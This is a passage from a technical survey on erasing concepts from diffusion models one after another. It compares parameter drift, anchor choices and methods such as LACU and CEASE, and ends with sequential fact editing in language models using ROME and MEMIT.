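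Both procedures removed the same concepts from the same model, so overlap between those concepts cannot by itself explain why sequential erasure did so much more harm. However, the sequential runs trained for a fixed number of steps per request, the default in each method's original paper, whereas the simultaneous runs stopped once they had erased the targets in 99% of test images. Some of the damage may therefore come from training each sequential edit longer than necessary.

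### How far the weights move

Lee and colleagues found that parameter drift, the distance from the original weights, was about the same for sequential and simultaneous erasure after the first request. Drift then grew with every sequential edit but hardly changed in the simultaneous runs as the list of targets grew. When the researchers erased each concept from a separate copy of the original model, each copy drifted about as far as the simultaneous model did, so erasing twelve concepts together moved the weights little more than erasing one.

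To check whether the extra drift came from extra training, they repeated the comparison and stopped each procedure at 99% erasure, testing every 100 steps. In the table, the sequential figures are totals over all requests so far, while each simultaneous figure is for a single run from the original weights.

| Targets erased | Sequential steps | Simultaneous steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 300 |
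| 2 | 700 | 400 |
| 3 | 1,200 | 800 |
| 4 | 1,300 | 700 |
| 5 | 1,900 | 1,300 |
| 6 | 2,100 | 2,100 |

At six targets, both procedures had taken 2,100 steps, but the sequential model had drifted much further, so the number of steps cannot explain the difference in drift. The control is weaker evidence about retention, because it doesn't show how much ability the sequential model would have kept if the main experiment had also stopped early.

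The table also shows why developers would want sequential erasure to work. Handling the six requests as they arrive takes 2,100 steps with sequential erasure but 5,600 with simultaneous erasure, because each new simultaneous run repeats all the earlier erasures.

Lee and colleagues do not establish why erasing concepts simultaneously causes so little drift. The toy example with celebrities A and B shows part of the reason. Erasing both at once moves W by 1.12, while erasing them one after the other moves it by 1.28 in either order, because the second edit corrects only its own target without taking the first edit's result into account.

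In a linear layer, though, this effect has a limit. Suppose each edit makes the smallest change that gives its target a fixed output, and let p be the closest weights to the original that satisfy all the requests. Making all the edits at once produces p. When the edits are made one after another, none of them can move the weights further from p, because each moves them to the closest point that satisfies its request, and p satisfies that request too. The final weights are therefore no further from p than the original weights were, so they are at most twice as far from the original weights as p is.

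This limit does not apply to fine-tuning, because fine-tuning does not make the smallest possible change. Any sequential drift beyond a factor of two would have to come from how training moves the weights, or from requests whose desired outputs change along the way, not from the list of targets itself.

### Does drift cause the collapse?

Lee and colleagues support the link between drift and lost ability with the bound given earlier, which comes from a Taylor expansion around the original weights. They take it to mean that the loss on retained concepts grows in proportion to drift, but the bound only sets a maximum on the harm a given amount of drift can do.

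Lee and colleagues also estimated the curvature of the retention loss by adding random noise to the weights and dividing the change in slope by the size of the noise. The estimates were small, rising from 0.004 at the lowest noise level to 0.027 at the highest. They conclude that the model is in a flat region of the loss, where the size of the update matters most.

A flat region would make drift less dangerous, because the weights could move a long way without doing much harm. Drift could explain the collapse only if the weights left that region. This is plausible, since the curvature rose with distance, but the expansion around the original weights would then no longer be reliable.

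Random noise can also miss the directions in which the loss curves most. If a layer has a million weights and its loss has a curvature of 1 in one direction and 0 in all others, a random nudge would typically give an estimate of about 0.001, while the bound depends on the full value of 1. Unlike random noise, erasure targets the matrices that process concept names, and retained concepts are likely to be sensitive to changes there.

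### Similar concepts, shared anchors and sudden erasure

Three smaller experiments examine the direction of the edits. In the first, Lee and colleagues erased the style "Abstractionism" and tested the other styles. Styles with text embeddings closer to the target's were retained less well, and their keys and values in cross-attention changed more. The geometric explanation predicts this pattern, and the earlier single-erasure experiments showed a similar one. Similarity can help predict which concepts degrade first, but it is the same whether the concepts are erased sequentially or simultaneously, so it cannot explain why sequential erasure does more harm.

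The second experiment compared the weight changes from separate erasures. With anchor-based methods, erasing different targets that shared an anchor changed the weights in highly correlated ways. Lee and colleagues infer that training mostly relearns the anchor's representation and writes it over the target. If so, nearly the same weight change could erase many targets at once, which would fit the low drift of the simultaneous runs.

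If edits tend to change the weights in similar directions, making them in sequence could increase drift. Twelve equal changes in one direction move the weights twelve times as far as one change, while twelve perpendicular changes of the same size move them only about 3.5 times as far. This is a conjecture, because the correlated changes were made to separate copies of the model. In a real sequence, the first edit may already have made some of the change needed to erase the next target.

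The third experiment mixed the original weights θ₀ with the edited weights θ:

θ(a) = (1 − a) · θ₀ + a · θ.

As a increased from 0 to 1, many target concepts stayed recognisable in nearly 100% of images until a reached a certain value, and then recognition dropped to zero. That value differed between concepts. The retention scores also changed abruptly.

Steady drift in the weights can therefore cause a sudden loss. A retained concept may look unharmed through several erasures and then vanish after the next, even if that erasure changed the weights no more than the earlier ones did. An average over many concepts smooths out these sudden losses, because concepts reach their thresholds after different numbers of erasures.

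### Four ways to preserve more

Lee and colleagues added four techniques to the existing erasure methods. The simplest is a norm penalty, which adds to the training loss

λ · ‖θ − θ_prev‖ₚᵖ,

where θ_prev is the model after the previous request and λ sets the strength. With p = 1 the penalty favours changing few weights, and with p = 2 it discourages large changes to any single weight. It does not measure the distance from the original model, so many small permitted changes can still add up.

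Selective fine-tuning multiplies each weight by its gradient for the current erasure, then updates only the weights for which this product is largest in magnitude.

Merging avoids the chain of edits. The developer erases each target from a separate copy of the original model, keeps only the largest weight changes in each copy, and averages the results. But averaging weakens each edit, and the interpolation experiment shows that a slightly weakened edit may fail completely. Edits that change the weights in similar ways are weakened less, which may be one reason merging works at all for those targets.

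The fourth technique, gradient projection, restricts the direction of each edit. A language model lists concepts related to the target, and the developer keeps those with similar text embeddings. If C holds these embeddings, one per column, the matrix

P = C(CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀ

projects any vector onto the space they span. Training then replaces the gradient g for the key and value matrices with (I − P)g. A plain gradient step of this kind leaves the keys and values of every listed concept, and of every combination of listed concepts, exactly as they were.

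The same property limits how well the method can erase a target. If the target's embedding were a combination of the protected ones, the projected step could not change its keys or values either. The closer a target is to its protected neighbours, the less the step can change its keys and values.

All the add-ons improved retention, particularly across domains. Merging gave the best overall retention of the three that don't use the concepts' meanings. Gradient projection preserved the most in-domain concepts in both sequences, but in the object sequence its cross-domain retention was slightly worse than with merging or selective fine-tuning. Combining it with the other add-ons improved retention further, and Lee and colleagues recommend starting with gradient projection plus selective fine-tuning.

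These results are better evidence about causes than the Taylor bound, because the team changed the procedure and observed what happened. They show that the collapse is largely avoidable over twelve requests, but they do not isolate the length of the drift as the cause, because each method also does something else. Merging also starts every edit from the original weights, selective fine-tuning also chooses where to edit, and gradient projection protects particular directions. In-domain retention stayed below cross-domain retention with every generic add-on, so overlap between similar concepts still mattered after the drift had shrunk.

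### Ten mixed targets, thirteen methods

In *Locality-Aware Continual Unlearning for Diffusion Models*, George, Murata and colleagues (2025) made a larger comparison. They removed ten very different concepts from Stable Diffusion v1.5 one at a time, including Pikachu, Brad Pitt, golf balls, the style of Van Gogh and bananas. They tested every method with the concepts in five random orders and averaged the results. They used a vision-language model to check whether each picture showed the concept in question.

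The table gives percentages for seven of the thirteen methods. "Related" prompts test concepts similar to the targets, such as Impressionism for Van Gogh, and "general" prompts test unrelated concepts. LACU is George and colleagues' own method.

| Method | Erased after 10 | Related, after 1 / 5 / 10 | General, after 1 / 5 / 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACE | 97 | 69 / 6 / 3 | 83 / 3 / 2 |
| ESD-x | 96 | 55 / 29 / 9 | 77 / 28 / 8 |
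| Adaptive Guided Erasure | 99 | 49 / 36 / 15 | 82 / 55 / 23 |
| Concept Ablation | 90 | 73 / 58 / 34 | 84 / 64 / 34 |
| Sculpting Memory | 73 | 70 / 72 / 58 | 84 / 78 / 67 |
| Gradient projection | 83 | 68 / 69 / 61 | 85 / 78 / 71 |
| LACU | 90 | 84 / 80 / 72 | 89 / 87 / 87 |

The results for MACE show most clearly how much it matters whether concepts are erased together or one after another. After Lu and colleagues and Sun and colleagues each used it to erase 100 celebrities in one operation, the model still drew 85% to 92% of the retained celebrities recognisably. Applying it five times in a row left general retention at 3%. The tests used different models, concepts and judges, but these differences are unlikely to explain a gap of more than 80 points, especially since the sequence erased only five targets.

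Concept Ablation and LACU provide the clearest test of the two explanations. Both erased the same ten targets from the same model, and both removed 90% of them according to the judge. General retention was 34% with one method and 87% with the other. A geometric limit set by those ten targets would have limited retention equally for both methods.

Gradient projection and Sculpting Memory preserved about twice as much as Concept Ablation, but they also erased less. Sculpting Memory's erasure score fell from 96% after one request to 73% after ten, so some of its advantage comes from leaving more of the targets in place.

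How accuracy falls as erasures accumulate also depends on the method. The losses given here assume that the unedited model's accuracy of 89% also holds for the general prompts. Concept Ablation lost 5 points after one erasure, 25 after five and 55 after ten, roughly in proportion to the number of erasures. MACE's losses grew faster than that, from 6 points with the first erasure to an average of about 20 with each of the next four, which left its accuracy close to zero. Gradient projection lost 4 points with the first erasure and less than 2 with each later one. Three measurements per method give only a rough curve, but they are enough to show that damage does not accumulate in the same way for every method.

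### Why LACU preserves more

LACU chooses a different anchor for each prompt. A picture of an apple on a chopping board might become another red fruit on the same board, while the Apple logo on a laptop becomes a different company's logo. A language model proposes ten such replacements for each of 100 prompts, and LACU picks the one that the image model already treats most like the original. It measures this by the distance

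d(p, q) = average of ‖Φ(x_t, p, t) − Φ(x_t, q, t)‖²,

where Φ is the model's noise prediction, p and q are the two prompts, and the average runs over the same noisy inputs for both. The smaller the distance, the less the model has to change.

LACU uses the same distance to find the ten concepts nearest to the target. It recalculates the distances before every erasure, since earlier edits may have changed them. During each erasure, it trains the model to keep its previous predictions for these neighbours and for some random general prompts, a technique called replay. It also penalises the squared distance between the new and previous weights.

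George and colleagues tested the drift penalty and replay separately and together over ten erasures, with 91% to 92% erasure in each case. With the penalty alone, related retention was 39% and general retention was 78%. These rose to 61% and 85% with replay alone, and to 74% and 87% with both. Both methods helped, but replay, which protects what the model does with nearby concepts, helped more than the penalty, which keeps the weights close to their earlier values. A stronger penalty might have changed that ranking, though it could also have weakened the erasure.

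The choice of anchor mattered just as much. With a fixed generic anchor, and with replay and the penalty still in place, related retention fell to 41% and general retention to 55% after ten erasures. After one erasure, this version had kept 88% on both measures, about as much as the full method, so a test with a single target would have missed the difference.

Carefully chosen anchors were not enough to prevent damage either. Adaptive Guided Erasure (Bui and colleagues) uses such anchors, and it kept 95.6% of retained objects when five were erased at once. After five erasures in sequence, it kept 55% on general prompts and 36% on related ones. Protecting related concepts seems to matter more when each edit builds on the damage left by the last.

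LACU's related retention still fell from 84% to 72%. Overlap between concepts may explain some of this loss. George and colleagues found styles harder to separate than objects or people because styles' features are shared more widely. They also note that nobody has shown how well their method or its competitors would work over hundreds or thousands of sequential requests.

### Deleting one image at a time

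Longer sequences exist for a narrower task called data unlearning, which aims to make a model behave as if it had never trained on a particular image, while keeping its ability to draw the concept the image shows. For example, after unlearning one photograph of a dog, the model should draw dogs as well as before.

In *Continual Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models via Transition-Based Regularization*, Jeong, Kim and colleagues (2026) deleted 50 images one after another from a model that draws faces. Ordinary fine-tuning on the remaining images gave an FID of 20 but hardly removed the targets. NegGrad, which uses gradient ascent, destroyed the model, with an FID of 441. EraseDiff reached 141. ReTrack, which steers the model from a deleted image towards similar images in the remaining data, reached 31, and their own method, which builds on ReTrack, reached 26.

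In a separate test with 100 deletions, ReTrack's FID was 27 and the new method's was between 22 and 26, depending on its settings. This suggests that quality need not fall sharply between 50 and 100 deletions. The results don't show that quality improved with more deletions, because the two tests used different images and the scores varied between runs.

The damage also varied with the model. Jeong and colleagues deleted 48 memorised images from Stable Diffusion v1.4 and tested it on COCO captions. The CLIP score fell from 26.6 to 14.0 with NegGrad, but was 26.8 with EraseDiff, as good as before. Yet EraseDiff had badly damaged the face model after about as many deletions, and Lee and colleagues found that it lost retention within twelve concept erasures. The number of edits alone therefore doesn't predict the damage well. Removing one picture is also a much smaller change than removing everything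 a model has learned about a style, so these results cannot show that a model would keep its other abilities after 100 sequential concept erasures.

Later deletions can also undo earlier ones. Jeong and colleagues tracked the first deleted image through later requests and found that the model's reconstructions sometimes became more similar to it again. Their method records how each deletion changed the model's predictions on a few noisy copies of the image, then penalises later edits only if they reverse that change. On Stable Diffusion, 98.6% of the deletions succeeded by the end of the sequence, compared with 91.7% for ReTrack. Penalising any departure from the post-deletion predictions gave 92.4%, so it helped to let the model change in other directions.

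Erased concepts can return even without another erasure. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model on pictures of other celebrities, and recognition of the 100 celebrities erased with ESD rose from 14% to 95%.

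## Erasing one hundred concepts one after another

The erasure sequences described so far stopped at ten or twelve concepts. Wu and colleagues erased 100 concepts one after another from Stable Diffusion v1.4. After erasure with five of the seven existing methods they tried, the model could draw almost no other celebrities recognisably. With their own method, CEASE, recognition of these celebrities fell by less than five points.

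### One hundred celebrities

The team ran three erasure sequences, one each for 100 celebrities, 100 artistic styles, and 100 objects or characters. All targets in a sequence have the same anchor ("person", "art" or "object"). A second list contains 100 concepts of the same kind that the model should retain. In the celebrity test, a vision-language model identifies the person in each picture. The everyday prompts are 1,000 COCO captions, and FID is computed against the unedited model's pictures.

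The table gives the scores after the hundredth celebrity was erased. "Gradient projection" is the technique that preserved the most in-domain concepts over twelve erasures. Here it is added to the method of Kumari and colleagues.

| Method | Erased celebrities recognised (%) | Retained celebrities recognised (%) | COCO CLIP score | COCO FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 88.0 | 70.6 | 26.5 | 0 |
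| RECE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 16.3 | 616.5 |
| Gradient projection | 0.0 | 0.0 | 14.2 | 303.9 |
| UCE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 | 241.4 |
| Kumari and colleagues | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.3 | 50.7 |
| Sculpting Memory | 1.0 | 0.3 | 25.3 | 47.5 |
| ESD | 23.0 | 12.9 | 22.0 | 61.5 |
| *SPEED* | 0.3 | 54.4 | 22.1 | 107.2 |
| CEASE | 3.5 | 65.9 | 26.2 | 46.2 |

RECE, UCE and gradient projection ruined the model for every kind of prompt, and the sample pictures are black or full of noise. Sculpting Memory and the method of Kumari and colleagues erased the celebrities that the model was supposed to keep, but did much less harm to everyday prompts.

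*SPEED* had the opposite result. The model kept about three-quarters of its ability to draw the retained celebrities, but its everyday pictures deteriorated badly. A likely reason is that SPEED and CEASE explicitly protect the same retained celebrities that the test uses, but not the COCO captions. The retention figures for these two methods therefore don't show what happens to celebrities who were neither erased nor protected.

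Gradient projection, which helped over twelve requests, may have failed over one hundred partly because each request involved too much training. Wu and colleagues trained it for 2,000 steps per celebrity, or 200,000 in all. They trained the method of Kumari and colleagues for only 100 steps per celebrity, and its everyday pictures deteriorated far less. In the style sequence, gradient projection had 1,000 steps per request, and its COCO FID was 85.9, compared with 303.9 for celebrities. Styles and celebrities are different targets, though, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training length.

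With objects and characters, the unedited model drew 78.6% of the retained concepts recognisably. The figure was 71.0% after CEASE, 66.2% after *SPEED*, 27.7% after ESD and below 3% after every other method. With styles, CEASE had a COCO FID of 50.3, against 188.8 for *SPEED*. Wu and colleagues call this a 73% reduction from the strongest earlier method. Sculpting Memory had an even lower FID, 42.5, but it damaged the retained styles much more than CEASE did.

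### How small shifts add up

CEASE builds on *SPEED*, which tries to confine each edit to directions that the retain set doesn't use. It applies a singular value decomposition to C₀C₀ᵀ, where C₀ holds the retained embeddings, and keeps the directions whose singular values are close to zero. If P projects onto those directions, the edit ΔP satisfies

(ΔP)C₀ ≈ 0.

UCE only penalises changes to the retain set, so it generally leaves a small error on every retained concept. The projection nearly eliminates that error, but it does not protect prompts outside the span of the retain set.

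Each edit in the sequence handles one target, so it again has the form Δᵢ = αᵢβᵢᵀ. After N edits, the squared length of the total shift is

‖Σᵢ Δᵢc‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ (βᵢᵀc)(αᵢᵀαⱼ)(βⱼᵀc).

*DeltaEdit* (Cao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) had already used this decomposition for edits to facts in language models. One hundred edits give 100 single-edit terms (i = j) and 9,900 cross terms. A cross term is large only if both edits respond to the prompt and shift its output in similar directions. It is zero if the directions are perpendicular and negative if the shifts partly cancel.

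Suppose the output for an ordinary prompt has length 1, each edit shifts it by 0.05, and the picture fails once the total shift reaches 0.5. The table shows how the total depends on the directions of the shifts.

| Directions of the shifts | After 10 edits | After 25 | After 100 | Edits until the picture fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0.50 | 1.25 | 5.00 | 10 |
| Cosine of 0.5 between any two | 0.37 | 0.90 | 3.55 | 14 |
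| Cosine of 0.1 between any two | 0.22 | 0.46 | 1.65 | 28 |
| Perpendicular | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 100 |

Independent random directions typically produce about the same total shift as perpendicular ones, because their positive and negative cross terms cancel on average. A slight but consistent overlap produces a much larger one. If every pair of directions has a cosine of 0.1, cross terms make up 91% of the squared shift after 100 edits.

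The length of the shift doesn't accelerate in any row of the table. The damage can accelerate only if small shifts do little harm to the pictures and larger ones ruin them, as in this example, or if the edits grow.

Edits can grow in a sequence because each one depends on the current weights. Leaving out the projections, α for the i-th target is

αᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁(c* − cᵢ),

where Wᵢ₋₁ is the matrix after the previous edit, c* is the anchor's embedding and cᵢ the target's. If earlier edits have widened the gap between the two outputs, the next edit has to be larger and may widen the gap for later targets. If every edit made the next one 5% larger, the hundredth would be 125 times the size of the first. Wu and colleagues did not measure this feedback, so it remains only a possible cause of acceleration.

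### The trouble with one anchor

Wu and colleagues split each prompt embedding into a part along the anchor and a perpendicular remainder:

c = s·c* + c⊥.

An edit's response to the prompt then has two parts as well:

βᵢᵀc = s(βᵢᵀc*) + βᵢᵀc⊥.

Every edit in the celebrity sequence uses the same c*, the embedding of "person". The embeddings of celebrities' names are probably all somewhat similar to it. If so, the edits all respond to "person" with the same sign, and their effects on any prompt with a "person" component tend to add up.

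The developer redirects every target to "person", but these edits also change the output for "person" itself. An erased celebrity's name can therefore produce something other than a generic person. In Wu and colleagues' examples of existing methods, the prompt for Tom Cruise produced noise instead of a generic portrait after 100 edits.

A shared anchor also makes the α vectors more similar, since each is the anchor's output minus a target's output. Suppose all these outputs have length 1 and every pair has the same cosine. Then the α vectors of two edits with the same anchor have a cosine of 0.5, however different the two celebrities are. If each target had its own anchor, the cosine would be 0. In the table above, the picture fails after 14 edits at a cosine of 0.5 and lasts for 100 at a cosine of 0.

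LACU avoids this problem by choosing a different anchor for each prompt, whereas CEASE keeps the shared anchor and protects it.

### Protecting the anchor and avoiding old directions

*SPEED* already forces a few embeddings, such as that of the empty prompt, to give exactly the same output as before. CEASE adds the anchor to this list, so that

Δᵢc* = 0, and therefore βᵢᵀc* = 0.

The "person" part of a prompt then no longer triggers any edit. The rest of the prompt still can, so CEASE also limits the overlap between new and old output directions. It adds all past edits into one matrix and extracts that matrix's dominant output directions, Û. It then multiplies the new edit by I − ÛÛᵀ to remove the component along those directions, but only if past edits have already changed the current target's output substantially. Storing only the sum saves memory, but the sum may lack directions in which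 past edits cancelled out.

Wu and colleagues tested the two constraints separately on the 100 celebrities.

| Version | Erased celebrities recognised (%) | Retained celebrities recognised (%) | COCO CLIP score | COCO FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither constraint (*SPEED*) | 0.3 | 54.4 | 22.1 | 107.2 |
| Avoiding old directions | 1.5 | 63.7 | 25.5 | 59.7 |
| Protecting the anchor | 3.5 | 65.2 | 26.2 | 48.6 |
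| Both (CEASE) | 3.5 | 65.9 | 26.2 | 46.2 |

Protecting only the anchor lowered the FID by 58.6 points from the original 107.2, compared with 61 points for the full method. More than half of the original FID therefore came from leaving a single embedding unprotected, which is an avoidable design choice.

Avoiding old directions also lowered the FID by 47.5 points on its own, but by only a further 2.4 points once the anchor was protected. The two constraints seem to prevent much of the same damage, which makes sense if the shared anchor is the main reason edits reinforce one another.

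The constraints slightly weakened erasure. The judge recognised 3.5% of the erased celebrities with the constraints, compared with 0.3% without them. This difference is probably too small to explain the large improvement on everyday prompts. The constraints account for about 2% of the editing time, and CEASE completes a request in about 13 seconds.

### The curve from 10 to 100 edits

Wu and colleagues measured the celebrity sequence after 10, 25, 50, 75 and 100 edits. COCO FID rose over the sequence with the existing methods but stayed roughly level with CEASE, which had a lower FID and a higher CLIP score than SPEED at every checkpoint. CEASE's FID ended at 46.2, so most of that distance from the unedited model must have appeared within the first ten edits, before the curve flattened. However, harmless changes also raise FID when it is measured against the unedited model's pictures.

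The team also tracked interference, measured as the squared shift in the value outputs minus the latest edit's contribution. On everyday prompts, interference from *SPEED* grew steadily, while interference from RECE left the plotted range within the first ten edits. RECE was also numerically unstable. When the team reran the version in the results table, it stopped at request 61 because a matrix it had to invert had become singular.

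With *SPEED*, interference on the prompt for Tom Cruise rose sharply in the final edits. The rise may simply reflect his own erasure, although it looks like a threshold. He comes near the end of the alphabetical list of targets in the *SPEED* benchmark, from which Wu and colleagues adapted theirs. If they kept that order, he was erased shortly before the rise. The measure subtracts only the latest edit, so it would count the intended change to the output for his prompt as interference once the next celebrity was erased.

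The order in which concepts were erased made little difference to CEASE. Over five random orders, its COCO FID averaged 46.3, with a standard deviation of 0.7. Wu and colleagues did not report the same test for the methods that collapsed, for which an unlucky order might matter more.

### One hundred at once

*SPEED* reports erasing 10, 50 and 100 celebrities in a single operation on the same model. The COCO FID, again measured on 1,000 captions against the unedited model's pictures, was 30.0, 39.2 and 45.0 respectively. Most of the change was already present at ten celebrities, and going from 50 to 100 added less than six points. With all 100 erased, the CLIP score was 26.2, and a face recogniser identified 85.5% of the retained celebrities, compared with 89.7% before the edit.

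When Wu and colleagues used this method 100 times in a row, the FID was 107.2 and the CLIP score was 22.1. CEASE, also used in sequence, had an FID of 46.2 and a CLIP score of 26.2, almost the same as the simultaneous edit. Its two constraints therefore seem to remove nearly all the extra damage that erasing concepts one at a time does to images from everyday prompts.

However, erasing concepts one after another can't be the only reason the model collapsed under UCE. In the *SPEED* tests, UCE also ruined the model when it erased all 100 celebrities at once, with an FID of 185.5 and a CLIP score of 13.5.

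These comparisons depend on settings that differ between the two papers. When erasing many celebrities, *SPEED* treated a direction as unused by the retain set if its singular value was below 0.0001, while Wu and colleagues set the limit at 0.1. The higher limit lets edits use more directions that matter to the retained concepts, so it may explain some of the damage in the sequential run.

Such a comparison can be misleading. The method of Kumari and colleagues had an FID of 235.3 when it erased the celebrities all at once and 50.7 when it erased them in sequence, but differences in training are a more likely reason for this gap than sequential erasure being much safer. The ablation study of CEASE is stronger evidence because it varies the constraints within the same sequence.

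### When measured interference misleads

The decomposition explains why pictures improve when CEASE modifies *SPEED*, but the amount of interference doesn't predict which of two unrelated methods will preserve more. The clearest counterexample is UCE, which after 100 edits had slightly less interference than CEASE on everyday prompts and on Tom Cruise, yet a COCO FID five times as high. (The published plot doubles UCE's values, which puts its curves above those of CEASE.) UCE's interference was far higher only on the prompt "person", where it exceeded that of CEASE by three orders of magnitude.

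One reason may be that the measure covers only the value matrices of cross-attention, while UCE also changes the key matrices, which help determine where in the picture each word has an effect. A squared length also does not show whether the output has moved in a harmful direction. Several other methods had less measured interference than CEASE but produced worse pictures.

The derivation also assumes that each edit is a single product αβᵀ. That holds for closed-form edits to one target, but fine-tuning can change the weights in many directions. The account therefore fits the 107-point FID of *SPEED* better than the failures of ESD or gradient projection.

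### Does projection run out of room?

If CEASE completely blocked every past output direction, it would eventually run out of directions for new edits. The narrowest cross-attention layers in Stable Diffusion v1.4 have 320 output dimensions, so 320 edits in independent directions would use them up. The loss would be gradual. If the directions were random, the 101st edit would still keep about 83% of its length in those layers.

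If every edit used the same anchor, "person", the edits would interfere with each other much sooner. Each edit would have to move its target's output towards the output for "person", so blocking the direction of one edit would also block part of the next. In the simple model with equal cosines, the second target's output would end up halfway between the output for "person" and the original output for the first celebrity. Later targets' outputs would end up near an average of the output for "person" and the original outputs for all the earlier celebrities.

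CEASE limits both problems by blocking only the dominant directions, and only when past edits have clearly affected the current target. Cao and colleagues use the same kind of projection in language models, but they never block more than three-quarters of the output dimensions and drop the weakest past directions first. These approximate projections always leave room for another edit, but let it overlap with some earlier ones.

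There is a separate shortage on the input side, because each independent concept in the retain set uses up one of the 768 dimensions of the text embeddings. Once too few directions remain, *SPEED* has to treat weakly used ones as free, which disturbs the concepts it is supposed to protect. A longer retain list can therefore protect each concept less well. To limit this, *SPEED* removes concepts that the edit would hardly affect. When Van Gogh was the target, this filter lowered the average FID on four other artists from 48.2 to 38.0. Wu and colleagues ran *SPEED* without the filter.

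Researchers who train networks on one task after another have met the same limit. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) notes that orthogonal projection confines each new task to a smaller subspace and works poorly when the tasks' inputs overlap. *TRGP* (2022) describes an extreme case in which the projection removes the entire update, so the network learns nothing from the new task. According to *Sparsity and Heterogeneous Dropout for Continual Learning in the Null Space* (2022), the space left for new tasks can disappear after only a few tasks, though it lasts longer if each task uses few dimensions.

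More recent results are less discouraging. *Memory-Free Continual Learning with Null Space Adaptation for Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models* (2025) found about 314 directions still available in the most heavily used layer after ten tasks. In a longer sequence, the available share was nearly the same at step 50 as at step 1. The method counts both unused and weakly used directions as available, so new tasks don't necessarily reduce the number. But these models were learning new tasks, and erasing concepts may use up directions differently.

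After 100 edits, CEASE shows no sign of having reached such a limit. Wu and colleagues did not test longer sequences because evaluating each additional erasure requires thousands of new pictures. They also tested only models from the Stable Diffusion family and left newer designs such as FLUX to future work.

### Crowded concepts or careless edits?

In the celebrity sequence, the geometric and optimization explanations are hard to separate. The cosine between two α vectors is geometric, but much of it can come from the developer's choice to give every target the same anchor. *SPEED* and CEASE targeted the same celebrities in the same model, and both erased nearly all of them. The lower FID after CEASE therefore reflects a better procedure, even though it works by reducing geometric overlap.

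The directions of the edits matter, as well as how much the weights change. In tests of fact editing, *O-Edit* (2024) compared five methods that changed the weights by a similar total amount, and four of them failed at sequential editing.

How the model represents concepts also seems to matter. Wu and colleagues repeated the celebrity sequence on Stable Diffusion v2.1, which has a different text encoder, with 1,024 dimensions instead of 768.

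| Method on v2.1 | Erased celebrities recognised (%) | Retained celebrities recognised (%) | COCO FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 88.8 | 75.6 | 0 |
| UCE | 47.0 | 68.2 | 48.5 |
| *SPEED* | 12.2 | 72.0 | 41.9 |
| CEASE | 34.2 | 69.6 | 38.2 |

On v2.1, UCE no longer ruined the model, but it left nearly half the targets recognisable. *SPEED* removed most targets and preserved nearly all the celebrities meant to be kept, without either constraint it had needed on v1.4. Wu and colleagues conclude that CEASE still preserves more. That is true of its FID, but it was slightly worse at keeping the retained celebrities recognisable and erased far fewer targets.

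The extra dimensions may have given the edits more room. However, the new encoder also differs in other ways, and the same settings may produce weaker edits with it. Every method left more of the celebrities recognisable on v2.1 than on v1.4, except RECE, gradient projection and two others that fine-tune the weights.

Results can also differ between models with nearly the same representation. Stable Diffusion v1.4 and v1.5 have the same architecture and text encoder. After 100 erasures with ESD, the judge recognised 12.9% of the retained celebrities on v1.4 and 58.2% on v1.5. It recognised 23.0% of the erased celebrities on v1.4 and 79.2% on v1.5, so the same training settings were destructive on v1.4 and largely ineffective on v1.5.

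## Editing hundreds of facts in a language model

Researchers have run far longer sequences of edits on language models than on image models, mostly to change facts. A fact edit might make a model complete "The capital of Malaysia is" with "Singapore". It replaces an answer instead of removing one, but the calculation is almost the same as in a closed-form erasure. Long sequences of fact edits have also ruined models in similar ways.

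### How a fact edit works

The most common editing methods change the second matrix, W, in one or more feed-forward layers. The vector k that enters W is called a key, and the output Wk is called a value. The key comes from the last token of the subject ("Malaysia" in the example), so it represents the subject more than the whole sentence.

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, changes one fact in one layer. It first uses gradient descent to find an output v that would make the model answer "Singapore". It then adds to W the matrix

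Δ = δ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k), with δ = v − Wk.

C is KKᵀ, where the columns of K are keys from ordinary text. Of all the changes that make the matrix return v for the key k, ROME's alters the outputs for those ordinary keys the least.

MEMIT (Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer), by the same group, inserts thousands of facts at once and spreads them over several layers. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, write its solution for a single batch as

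Δ = (V₁ − WK₁)K₁ᵀ(K₁K₁ᵀ + K₀K₀ᵀ)⁻¹.

K₁ holds the keys of the new facts, V₁ holds their desired outputs, and K₀ holds the keys of the knowledge to preserve, usually 100,000 facts from Wikipedia. The formula is the same as the one for closed-form erasure, with V₁ in place of the anchors' outputs.

Most tests use CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements, so each edit contradicts what the model has learned. The success score is the share of edits that make the new answer more probable than the old one. The neighbourhood score is the share of related facts about other subjects for which the true answer stays more probable. Since both scores compare two answers, a ruined model tends to score about 50% on each.

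### Gradual loss, then sudden collapse

Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, edited two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, one fact at a time. With the editing method ROME, nearly every edit worked at first, but the model slowly forgot earlier edits and got worse at tasks such as judging the sentiment of film reviews. Then a single edit wiped out almost all the earlier edits and the model's other abilities, and further edits no longer worked. This happened after 100 to 1,000 edits, depending on the sample of facts. With MEMIT, another editing method, it happened after about 1,400 edits to GPT-J.

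With ROME, one bad edit was enough to break the model, even though the curve suggests a threshold number of edits. When the team made such an edit first, on an untouched model, it broke that model as well. On average, these edits moved the layer's weights about 400 times as far as normal ones. MEMIT had no such edits. A fact that triggered a collapse late in the sequence did no comparable harm when it was edited first.

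Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, traced ROME's sudden collapses to its code. To make an edit work in different contexts, ROME averages the subject's key over several prompts with random openings. The formula uses this average, k, throughout, but the code also used k°, the key from the bare prompt:

Δ = (v − Wk°)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k°).

If the two keys hardly overlap, the denominator is close to zero and the update becomes very large. Using the average everywhere removed the sudden collapses. After 5,000 edits in a row, GPT-J still rated the new answer as more probable than the old one for 98% of the edited facts, compared with 62% under the original code.

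*Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) points to the same mismatch. With consistent keys, editing the facts that had previously broken the model no longer broke it, but the model reliably gave the new answers only when the test prompt also began with one of the random openings.

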